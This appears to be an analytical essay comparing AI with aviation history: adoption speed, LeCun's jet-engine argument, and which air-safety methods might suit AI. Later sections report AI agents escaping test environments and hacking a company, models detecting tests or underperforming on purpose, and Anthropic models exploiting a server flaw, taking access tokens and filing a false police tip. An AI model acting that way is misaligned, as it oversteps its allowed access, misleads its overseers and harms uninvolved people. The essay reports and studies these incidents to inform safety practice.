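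Narayanan's slides show that AI adoption looks much wider when measured by users than by working hours. In 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which is consistent with AI saving a quarter of the time on the work it assists with, since a quarter of 3.5% is 0.875%. These figures date from before AI agents could work alone for hours, so they are surely too low for today.

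Other evidence from 2025 also suggested that AI adoption was slow. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% in a year. A December post on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025) reviewed surveys of American companies and found less adoption than the talk about AI would suggest. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses that autumn, roughly one firm in ten was using AI to produce its goods or services.

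Averages like these hide large differences. Kansas wheat farms had tractors while Carolina tobacco farms still used mules. Similarly, some firms, including Anthropic, have reorganized around AI while the economy as a whole has barely changed.

So Epoch and Narayanan can both be right. AI has set something like a record for the number of people who have tried it, but a household that bought a Model T had spent months of income on it and probably used it every week. Someone who has opened a chatbot a few times is more like an American in 1971 who had flown once.

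### The delays that software removes

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the dial-up internet of the 1990s. People who heard about the internet then had to wait for computers to get cheaper, and in the meantime got some practice at work or at a friend's house. Connections were slow and there weren't many websites, so people's use of the internet grew along with their skill. AI arrived on phones and computers that people already owned, over existing networks, so the equivalents of roads, filling stations and car loans were already in place.

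Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made AI spread only slightly faster, though it feels much faster because everyone has to decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it. They may be underestimating its effect. Of the car's first forty years, thirty passed before it reached 10% of households, and price and roads account for a large part of that delay.

Most of the remaining work is fitting AI into organisations. A hospital has to connect a model to its records, decide who checks the output, and find out who pays if a patient is harmed. Firms in regulated trades may need permission. Driverless cars have spread city by city, even though a company can copy their software in seconds.

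Unlike earlier machines, AI might shorten some of these delays itself. A car couldn't teach its owner to drive or build roads, but a model can explain how to use it and write the code that connects it to a hospital's records. It can't accept legal liability or make a patient trust it. I can't usefully guess whether this will happen, but if the slow stages begin to shrink in ordinary firms, and not just in AI companies, the electrification of factories will no longer be a good precedent.

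In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, Rosen argues that AI differs from the printing press and the Industrial Revolution in more than its number of users. She points to its speed, scale and persistence, and to how hard it is to hold anyone accountable for it. She worries that such comparisons make people feel they already know how to handle what is coming. As an example of the danger, she says American forces were ready to board a ship, at the risk of a confrontation with China, before they realised an AI had made up the intelligence report behind the operation.

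Her point about speed is hard to settle, since AI has been quick by some of these measures and slow by others. The argument about the ship is stronger. Slow adoption gives a country time to adjust to changes that depend on millions of people, such as job losses, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that a single user can make in an office where the stakes are high enough.

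## Jet engines and whether safety can wait until the machine exists

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks it is too early to worry about making superhuman AI safe. He argues that nobody could have made the jet engine safe before it was invented, yet engineers later made it extremely reliable. Mark Zuckerberg has said much the same about aeroplanes in general. The history supports LeCun's account of how engineers improve a machine, but it gives less support to waiting, because people understood some of the jet airliner's dangers long before it carried passengers.

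### LeCun's argument and its dates

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known version of the argument, which Fortune (2023) reported in June 2023. He imagined somebody in 1930 asking how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, he argued, because turbojets did not exist yet, and the same is true of human-level AI. He thought people feared AI because they couldn't imagine how something nobody has built could be safe.

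LeCun has also used other dates. That autumn he told the Financial Times, in an interview that Today in the Markets carries, that regulating the most advanced AI would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he used 1960 when responding to Yudkowsky's fear that a slightly flawed superintelligence would escape control as soon as someone switched it on. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people in it without a test flight and hoping it doesn't blow up. People also repeat the argument with the year 1920.

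| Date | What the comparison is about | The jet at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Safety before the invention | No turbojet patent |
| 1925 | Regulation | Maxime Guillaume had applied for a French patent in 1921, but nobody could build his engine |
| 1930 | Engineering | Frank Whittle applied for a British patent in January |
| 1960 | Testing | Airlines had flown jets across the Atlantic since 1958 |

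The 1925 version is the weakest, because many governments already had rules for aeroplanes by then, and an international convention of 1919 required airworthiness certificates. Lawmakers could not have written a rule about turbine blades, but they could require an airliner to be airworthy whatever engine it used. The rules that later covered jets grew out of those early ones.

The 1930 version is better, though someone could have asked Whittle the question that year. In the 1960 version, LeCun no longer claims that safety work would be premature, only that no sane developer would skip the testing. Someone could agree with that and still want the safety work to start now.

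LeCun has doubted for years that developers would be so careless. Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) reproduces a half-joking Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require a series of stupid mistakes, which he likened to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off.

In a 2016 interview with the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag, Zuckerberg compared people who worried about AI to someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. He said people built planes first and took care of safety afterwards, and that nobody would ever have built one if they had put safety first. According to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he also said machines would go on serving people "unless we really mess something up".

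The Wrights don't fit Zuckerberg's argument well, since they worked on control for years before adding an engine. The English engineer George Cayley was writing about how to keep a flying machine stable as early as 1809. But Zuckerberg would be right to object to a demand for *complete* safety. Wilbur Wright could not have met that demand in 1903, and neither could anyone else for decades.

### From Whittle's patent to a reliable engine

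A turbojet squeezes air with a compressor, burns fuel in the compressed air and lets the hot gas spin a turbine on the way out. The turbine drives the compressor, and the gas leaving the back pushes the aeroplane forward. Whittle was a 22-year-old officer in the Royal Air Force when he applied for his patent. The Air Ministry showed little interest, partly because its turbine expert, A. A. Griffith, thought the engine would be too inefficient. In 1935 Whittle let the patent lapse because he couldn't spare the £5 renewal fee.

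Whittle's first engine ran on a test stand in April 1937. It sped up out of control, and closing the fuel valve made no difference, because leaked fuel had collected inside and kept burning. Hans von Ohain, working separately in Germany, got an engine into the air first, in the Heinkel He 178 in August 1939. Whittle's flew in May 1941.

These engines wore out quickly. Whittle's was cleared for ten hours of flying. The Jumo 004, which powered German jet fighters from 1944, lasted about 10 to 25 hours, partly because Germany was short of the nickel and chromium that help steel withstand heat. Some airliner engines now run for more than 20,000 hours before they need an overhaul.

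Engine failures in flight also fell, from about 40 shutdowns per 100,000 hours in airline jet engines in the early 1960s to fewer than one today. A pilot who flew 800 hours a year in a four-engine jet could once expect more than one shutdown a year. Flying the same hours in a modern twin-engine jet, a pilot could expect one in over 60 years.

Engineers achieved this much as LeCun describes, by running engines on the ground until they broke and then fixing what failed. They also designed aeroplanes to keep flying after losing an engine. If each of two engines becomes 40 times less likely to fail, a double failure becomes 1,600 times less likely, provided the failures are independent.

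LeCun told TIME that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. TIME's editors added a note to his answer pointing out that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. Jets burn less fuel per mile high up, so the Comet cruised at up to 40,000 feet. The air pressure at that height is about 2.7 pounds per square inch, while the passengers needed about 10.9. The cabin wall had to withstand the difference of just over 8 pounds per square inch, more than in any earlier airliner. It stretched a little under this pressure on every flight.

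On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, and all 35 people aboard died. The airline grounded its Comets. Engineers did not yet know the cause, but they made about 60 changes, many of them to guard against fire, and flights resumed after ten weeks. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water. They repeatedly pumped water into the cabin and let it out again to imitate the pressure changes of successive flights. Compressed air would have made the cabin explode, but water hardly compresses, so the metal would only split and show where the crack began. The cabin split near an escape hatch. Wreckage that the Royal Navy raised from the sea off Elba had a similar crack, at an opening in the roof for a radio aerial. Metal fatigue, the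 slow growth of cracks under repeated loads, had destroyed the aircraft.

De Havilland had tested for fatigue and thought it had a wide margin.

| Cabin | Pressurised flights before it failed |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | About 18,000, all simulated |
| The Comet in the water tank | 3,057, of which 1,221 were real |
| The Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| The Comet lost near Naples | 900 |

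The company had misled itself by using the same test section twice. Engineers had first checked the section's strength by pumping it to about double the normal pressure. This permanently stretched the metal around the corners of the openings, and when the pressure came off, the surrounding skin squeezed the stretched metal, which slows the growth of cracks. The first test had therefore made the section much more durable than the airliners it was supposed to represent. An AI developer can make a similar mistake by testing a model for safety after training it on questions much like those in the test.

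De Havilland gave the Comet thicker skin and rounder openings, and the new version began the first transatlantic jet service in October 1958. Boeing's 707, whose designers had learned from the investigation, followed three weeks later and soon outsold the Comet.

### What people knew beforehand

The engines did not cause the Elba and Naples crashes. Someone listing the dangers of jet travel in 1930 would probably have thought of fire and flying turbine blades before the corner of a hatch. The Comet supports LeCun on this point. Nobody could have run the water-tank test in 1930, because it required a Comet.

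But the science was older than the turbojet. In the 1850s and 1860s the German engineer August Wöhler had shown that repeated loads can break a railway axle even when each load is far too small to break it alone. In 1921 Griffith, who later discouraged Whittle, published a theory of why cracks spread. The stress needed to spread a crack is inversely proportional to the square root of its length, so a crack four times as long will spread at half the stress. Griffith worked with glass, and others did not adapt his theory to metals until after the Second World War. In 1948 the novelist Nevil Shute, who had once worked for de Havilland, even published a book, *No Highway*, about an airliner whose tail is going to break off from metal fatigue.

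The first Comet flew in 1949 and passenger service began in May 1952, so De Havilland had about three years in which it could have tested a whole, fresh fuselage in a tank. The people on the two lost aircraft needed that safety work finished before passengers flew, whether or not it could have started before the invention.

Zuckerberg now relies on a different argument, but the Comet counts against it too. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his view that companies have a strong reason to make AI agents behave, because nobody will want one that ignores their wishes. He said Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security. De Havilland had just as strong a reason to build a safe aeroplane and believed it had done so, but the Comet broke up in flight and the company lost its lead over Boeing.

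### Technologies that never became safe

LeCun's choice of the turbojet could be criticised for survivorship bias. In a public debate in 2023, he listed old warnings that now look foolish, such as Socrates's fear that writing would ruin people's memories and the belief that train passengers couldn't breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. Critics point out that he picked only technologies that turned out well. His list can't show how often warnings are wrong, because it leaves out the ones that proved right.

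Other technologies turned out badly. In October 1930, the year of LeCun's imaginary question, the British airship R101 crashed in France on its way to India, killing 48 of the 54 people aboard. Engineers never made hydrogen airships safe enough for ordinary travel. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and two years later doctors warned a US government conference that the exhaust would slowly poison the public. They were right, but the United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

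TechSpot reports that LeCun said in 2023, "If you realize it's not safe you just don't build it." Britain did roughly that with airships, and scrapped its other big one within about a year. Germany kept flying them, so Britain's decision did not end the danger. Germany's Graf Zeppelin covered a million miles without killing a passenger, but that record did not prove that the design was safe. The Germans gave up airships only after the Hindenburg burned in 1937.

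Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, fears the same of AI companies, because a company that sets a stricter standard for itself falls behind its rivals. Leaded petrol is an even greater problem for LeCun's argument, because companies kept selling it for decades after people realised it was unsafe.

None of this means that AI will turn out like the airship. Choosing the airship because it failed would be as selective as choosing the jet because it succeeded. Besides citing successes, LeCun says how jets became safe: engineers built them, tested them and corrected what went wrong. By Hesse's causal test, his comparison holds if the same process can make AI safe.

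### Failures that nobody can learn from

The process worked for jets because people were still there to study each failure. The deadliest accident in aviation, a collision between two airliners on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. People who fear advanced AI worry about a failure so large that nobody would be left to investigate it or be able to try again.

Suppose developers build ten generations of AI, each with a 5% chance of failing irrecoverably. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If developers halve the risk with every generation, the total risk falls from 40% to about 10%, but half of that comes from the first generation, before they have learned anything. The Comet's designers learned most from the aircraft that failed, but AI developers would have to learn from systems that didn't, because these failures would be irrecoverable. LeCun would put the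 starting risk close to zero, and a calculation like this can't prove him wrong because it has to assume a starting risk.

LeCun also rejects the premise that AI is different in kind from earlier technological revolutions. In TVN24's *"Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*, a Polish report of a 2026 interview, he says it is just another set of tools. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues instead that a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives and that no technical way of controlling it is in sight. If LeCun is right, AI accidents will stay within the range that aviation survived.

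When physicists faced a possible irrecoverable failure, they started work on safety before the machine existed. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others worked out that it could not, three years before the first test. Enrico Fermi's team built several separate ways to shut down the first nuclear reactor before they started it.

LeCun could answer that these physicists had a good theory of the reactions they feared, and that AI researchers have no such theory of superintelligence. This difference makes the work harder for AI, but it is hardly a reason to build the machine before having the theory.

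### Building AI in stages

LeCun expects developers to learn from weaker machines before they build stronger ones. He said in 2023 that progress might first produce an AI as capable as a rat, and that it would not take over the world because it would run in a data centre with an off switch. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI evolves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity.

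This is a serious answer to Yudkowsky, because if it's true there will be warnings. But it requires the dangerous behaviour to appear in a weak system before a strong one, and to have the same cause in both. It also requires an off switch that works under the conditions that make someone need it. Whittle had a fuel valve in 1937, but it didn't stop the engine during a test he was standing beside.

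Early warnings are more likely if machines fail one at a time. Every Comet of that model had the same weak corners, but the planes had made different numbers of flights, so they didn't all break on the same day, and the airline could ground the rest. Copies of an AI model don't age separately, and an instruction that makes one copy misbehave may work on every copy at once.

Developers must also be willing to stop when they don't understand a failure. The Comets went back into service in March 1954 after engineers had fixed everything they could think of, but they hadn't found the actual fault. LeCun has not said how much understanding is enough to move to the next stage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a rule for this. According to Fauchet, Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits to AI's capabilities and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI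 well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, would let each company decide when to pause. He said in September 2026 that a company should pause if it notices that a product is unsafe, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". De Havilland would have met this standard until the first crash, because it hadn't noticed anything wrong.

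### Whether the machine exists yet

In May 2024 LeCun mocked the idea of urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he wrote that researchers first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. AI has since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for more than a century, but he has not changed his mind about language models. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

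LeCun concedes that current AI systems do well in coding and mathematics, where the material is predictable. But he points out in The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old does without training. On this view, the AI of 2026 is like a very good propeller aeroplane, and the equivalent of LeCun's turbojet is still to come.

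Even so, current AI systems, the propeller aeroplanes in this comparison, have begun to fail. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable" and blames leaky, badly designed test environments. He may well be right about the cause, but the Comet crashes were preventable too, and preventable incidents are a reason to improve the engineering now. It isn't too early to do that, because these systems already exist.

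LeCun's work makes it even harder for him to say that safety should wait. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build what he calls world models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). A world model predicts what the world will be like after a given action. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says superintelligence still requires a few conceptual breakthroughs. But he has a design and a company, which puts him roughly where Whittle was in 1936.

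He also has a safety plan. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him asking for systems that are controllable and safe "by design", not by fine-tuning, which means adjusting a model after its main training. He told TIME that developers should build in objectives that a system cannot violate. A system of this kind would consider a possible action *a* in the present situation *s*, use its world model *f* to predict the result *f(s, a)*, and then look for the action that

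- makes the predicted result as close as possible to the goal, and
- keeps that result within every guardrail.

This is a sensible idea, and LeCun worked on it before anyone had built the machine. People can already study one weakness, which is that the guardrails apply to the result the system predicts, so a harmful action can pass whenever the prediction is wrong. In the same way, the Comet passed because de Havilland expected its cabin to last far longer than it did. Somebody must also write the guardrails, a task LeCun compares to writing laws for people.

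Sceptics about superintelligence can still support early rules. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses fears of a machine takeover as science fiction, but calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful AI systems. It names aviation among the technologies that needed such oversight. LeCun said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards.

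If he is wrong about language models, there is less time to set those standards than his comparison suggests. Thirteen years passed between the first jet flight and the first paying jet passengers, and engineers still missed the weak corners. AI companies often release a model within months of training it.

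## How flying became safe, and which of its methods fit AI

Flying became safe over a century, partly because engines improved and partly because governments and airlines worked out how to license pilots, approve designs, investigate crashes and report near misses. A growing number of people want to copy these methods for AI. On 17 September 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wrote that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. In November the essay *Look to the Skies*, published by Regroup Playbook, proposed an AI counterpart to the UN's aviation agency. The air-safety researcher James Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, suggests that AI companies pool their safety data as airlines do.

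Each method works because of some fact about aircraft or the people who fly them, so it will work for AI only if something similar is true there.

### When the fatality rate fell

In 1930, about 28 passengers died on American airlines per 100 million passenger-miles. The rate was about 3 in 1940 and below 1 in most years of the 1950s, according to official US statistics. It varied from year to year because one bad crash could double it.

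In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk of flying on airlines worldwide in the jet age. They measured risk per boarding rather than per mile because most accidents happen near take-off or landing, so a long flight is not much riskier than a short one.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
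| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Most of the absolute improvement came early. The risk fell by nearly nine-tenths between 1930 and 1940, and more than half of the fall since the 1970s came between the first two rows of the table. The largest proportional fall in the table was recent, almost two-thirds between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017.

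These dates don't show which method made flying safe. In the 1930s American airlines had federal inspectors, but they also got radio beacons, better weather reports and all-metal airliners. They later got jets, flight simulators and alarms that warn a crew when the plane is too close to the ground. Anyone who claims that a rule made flying safe therefore needs to show how it prevented a particular kind of crash.

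### The industry that asked for rules

In the early 1920s anyone in the United States could buy a war-surplus aeroplane and sell rides in it, with no licence and no inspection. Manufacturers and would-be airlines asked Congress to regulate flying, because crashes by careless operators scared away passengers, investors and insurers. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, said aviation was the only industry that favoured being regulated by the government. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, his department began to license pilots and mechanics, inspect aircraft, write traffic rules and run the beacons that guided pilots at night.

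The department also investigated crashes, so it could end up judging its own beacons and inspectors. In 1935 an airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department mainly blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids. In 1938 Congress created a new aviation authority that included a separate Air Safety Board.

AI companies have asked for rules too. Regroup Playbook reports that Dario Amodei backed a "global standards body" in the summer of 2026, and that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI research. The airlines of 1926 had a stronger commercial reason to ask. Teo argues that without safety rules neither passengers nor crew would board, and civil aviation would never have grown. But ChatGPT spread quickly without such rules, because asking a chatbot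 for a recipe doesn't feel as dangerous as flying in a biplane. Her argument applies better to hospitals and banks, which may not use a model until someone they trust has checked it.

### What a type certificate approves

The Commerce Department approved its first aircraft design, a biplane called the Buhl Airster, in March 1927. Type certification now works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer and the regulator agree which rules apply to the new design.
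2. The manufacturer shows that the design meets each rule, using calculations, ground tests and test flights.
3. The regulator approves the design. It also approves the factory, to make sure that every copy matches.
4. Anyone who wants to change the design later needs approval for the change.
5. If a fault appears in service, the regulator can order every owner to fix it or stop flying.

The strictest rules cover failures that would destroy the aircraft. Regulators generally expect fewer than one such failure per billion flight hours. Test flights could never confirm that rate directly, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take more than 300 years to log a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of individual systems. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour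 only once in 10 billion hours.

Nobody can do this calculation for a language model. An engineer can say which pump moves the rudder and how often it fails, but a neural network has no list of parts with known jobs and failure rates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes a related point in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). Aviation's methods have assumed that designers can explain every aspect of a design, and the FAA finds that this assumption doesn't extend easily to systems that learn their behaviour from data.

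The FAA distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. Most of today's language models are closer to the first kind, since their weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same until the company releases a new version. So it is too strong to say that a regulator could never certify language models because they keep changing.

But a system's design can change even when the model's weights are fixed. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that developers can add a good deal of ability after training by letting a model reason for longer, sampling many answers, or giving it tools and a lasting memory. Ansari also found that the main legal thresholds, including the one in the EU AI Act, count only the computing power used in training. A regulator who approved only the weights wouldn't know what the finished system could do,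 much like one who approved an engine without knowing which aircraft it was for.

Aviation has also had trouble with changes made after an assessment. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave some flight-control software more power to push the nose down, and some of the FAA officials approving the aircraft didn't know how much more. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. This happened with an aircraft that took years to certify, so changes made after an assessment are a serious problem for AI products that companies update every few weeks.

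### The range in which someone has tested it

A type certificate also assumes a known operating range. Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer who used to work in flight testing, describes how test crews find the limits of an aircraft. They start where they trust the design most, taxiing along a runway, and then make one short flight around the airfield. After that they go a little faster or higher each time. The range they have tested sets the limits for ordinary pilots.

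O'Connor wants AI developers to do the same, but he admits that an AI's range has many more dimensions and that the same input can produce different outputs. Speed and height can also be measured on a scale, so an aircraft that flies safely at 300 and 400 knots will probably do so at 350. If a model handles tax questions and medical questions well, we have no similar reason to trust it with a question about both.

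His method would still suit a model with a narrow job. A company could let a model draft replies to customers, then send the routine ones, then issue small refunds, checking the error rate before each step. This would certify a use rather than a model, and it resembles what aviation regulators are trying. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) reports that the European aviation regulator published its first usable guidance on machine learning in 2021, for the least autonomous systems. In 2023 the regulator proposed extending this guidance to a second level, and it planned to issue guidance in 2028 for machines that act with no human intervention. People who want to certify AI the way aviation would are therefore asking for a method that aviation regulators haven't finished developing.

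### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 risk report that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe (reported in Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A model might also underperform on purpose. Anthropic suggests that such a model may be unwilling to do something dishonest that the test calls for, or may want to look harmless so that people will release it or watch it less closely.

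OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how a test worked respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although the obvious worry is the reverse. One possible explanation is that a model tries to get round a barrier it thinks is part of a puzzle, but leaves a barrier alone when it thinks it is real. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped to rank them, but they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. That is a serious problem for certification, because the billion-hour rule is about the rate.

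Even an unintelligent machine can pass a test by recognising it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in millions of its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the higher emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the boot. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in real use, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do. It works, but it finds problems only after the public has encountered them.

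Some AI accidents happen before a company releases the model. In July 2026 the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face included a model the public had never used. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares this to a new aeroplane falling on people during a test flight. A certificate required only for release would have come too late. Aviation also regulates the testing stage. In the United States an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, which normally keeps early test flights away from crowded areas. A rule about where companies may run untested models, and what those models may connect to, would be easier to write than a full certificate and would address what went wrong in July.

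### Investigation without blame

After a crash, investigators try to find out what happened and stop it from happening again, and leave guilt and compensation to the courts. Under the international rules, the country where the aircraft came down leads the investigation. The countries where it was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, may take part. The investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to finish within a year. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has no power to write rules or fine anyone. Its recommendations are influential because it is independent of the airlines and the FAA, and the law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

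Higgins gives landing gear alarms as an example of the result. Pilots used to forget to lower the gear, and an investigator could have stopped at blaming the pilot. Manufacturers instead fitted alarms that sound when the wheels are still up, which helps every later pilot who forgets.

Hassan Shahidi, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, thinks this habit of learning is particularly relevant to AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. AI investigators would start with one advantage over early crash investigators, because an AI company can keep every word that a model read and wrote. Airliners have carried flight recorders since about 1960, but for decades these stored only a few measurements.

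A transcript shows what an AI model did, but it is less useful for finding out why. Engineers can trace a crack in metal to its source and reproduce it, as they did with the Comet. A transcript includes any reasoning the model wrote down, but that reasoning may not be what produced the action. Investigators can rerun the model thousands of times from the same point, which nobody can do with a crash. This would show how often the failure happens, even if its cause remains unclear.

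AI also has no independent investigators. When something goes wrong, the company that built the model usually decides what to examine and what to publish, as the Commerce Department did with air crashes before 1938.

### Reporting the near misses

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too soon and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

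The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts may phone with questions, then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the sender, who keeps it as proof of having reported. If the FAA later pursues an unintentional violation, it will usually waive the penalty for anyone who reported within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

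In 1997 airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Higgins says its members decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data openly. They began to study recordings from ordinary flights as well as crashes, so an analyst might notice that approaches to a runway were getting too fast before a plane overran it. The team later calculated that the risk of death on US airlines fell by 83% in the ten years to 2008. That matches the fastest improvement in the table above, though newer aircraft must have contributed.

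Higgins puts the current risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. His figure reflects a very safe period that ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come close there, 85 of them very close. The FAA already had the data but had not moved the helicopter route, which shows that collecting reports improves safety only if someone acts on them.

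Near-miss reporting is probably the aviation method that suits AI best. Certification requires a design that engineers can explain, and crash investigation requires a crash, but a near-miss report requires only someone who noticed the problem and is willing to report it. This matters most to people who fear an irrecoverable failure, because nobody could learn from such a failure afterwards, only from smaller ones.

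AI has plenty of incidents to study. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took problematic steps, such as escaping from test environments or trying to get past monitors. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which summarises the report, adds that some of the cases came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour and that most had caused no known harm. Without shared categories, nobody can tell whether that total is alarming. Aviation analysts can count dangerously fast approaches per 1,000 landings, but AI researchers have no agreed unit for measuring how often models try to get past monitors.

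Higgins proposes a button on every AI product that would let users report a dangerous answer to the company and a shared safety body at the same time. This is a good idea for errors that people can see. But pilots know when they have nearly hit a mountain, while someone who gets a plausible but wrong answer about a drug dose may never find out. The best reporters of those errors are employees who read transcripts, and they would need something like NASA's promise because they have more to lose than users do.

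### Anthropic's October disclosure

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published an account of what its models had done on real websites during tests and internal work. It is a useful example because it has several parts of aviation's safety system but lacks others.

In most of the cases, a model ran into an obstacle and worked around it when it should have stopped. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the main ones. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's analysis tool and found a security flaw in a script on the server. It used the flaw to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Another model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load, or after the model closed it by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's map and used them to reach data that normally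 cost money.

In the best-known and simplest case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police appeal about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip through the page's form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but didn't cover submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

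The model sent the tip on 18 July. Five days later Anthropic began to review transcripts, but only those from its cybersecurity tests, where it found break-ins going back to April. After widening the search, it found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the police called the delay "unacceptable".

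Anthropic responded in ways an air-safety investigator would recognise. It searched for related cases, told the affected agencies and published its findings, including those that embarrassed it. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, much as an airline grounds a fleet. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that had rewarded models for getting around restrictions. This is like fitting the landing-gear alarm because it addresses a cause, not just the one form in Philadelphia.

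Some of the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every reported case when it tested them, but by then it knew what those cases looked like. It judged the real-world impact minimal, and no outside body is responsible for checking that judgement. It also kept most of the affected organisations anonymous at their request, which protects their systems but makes checking harder.

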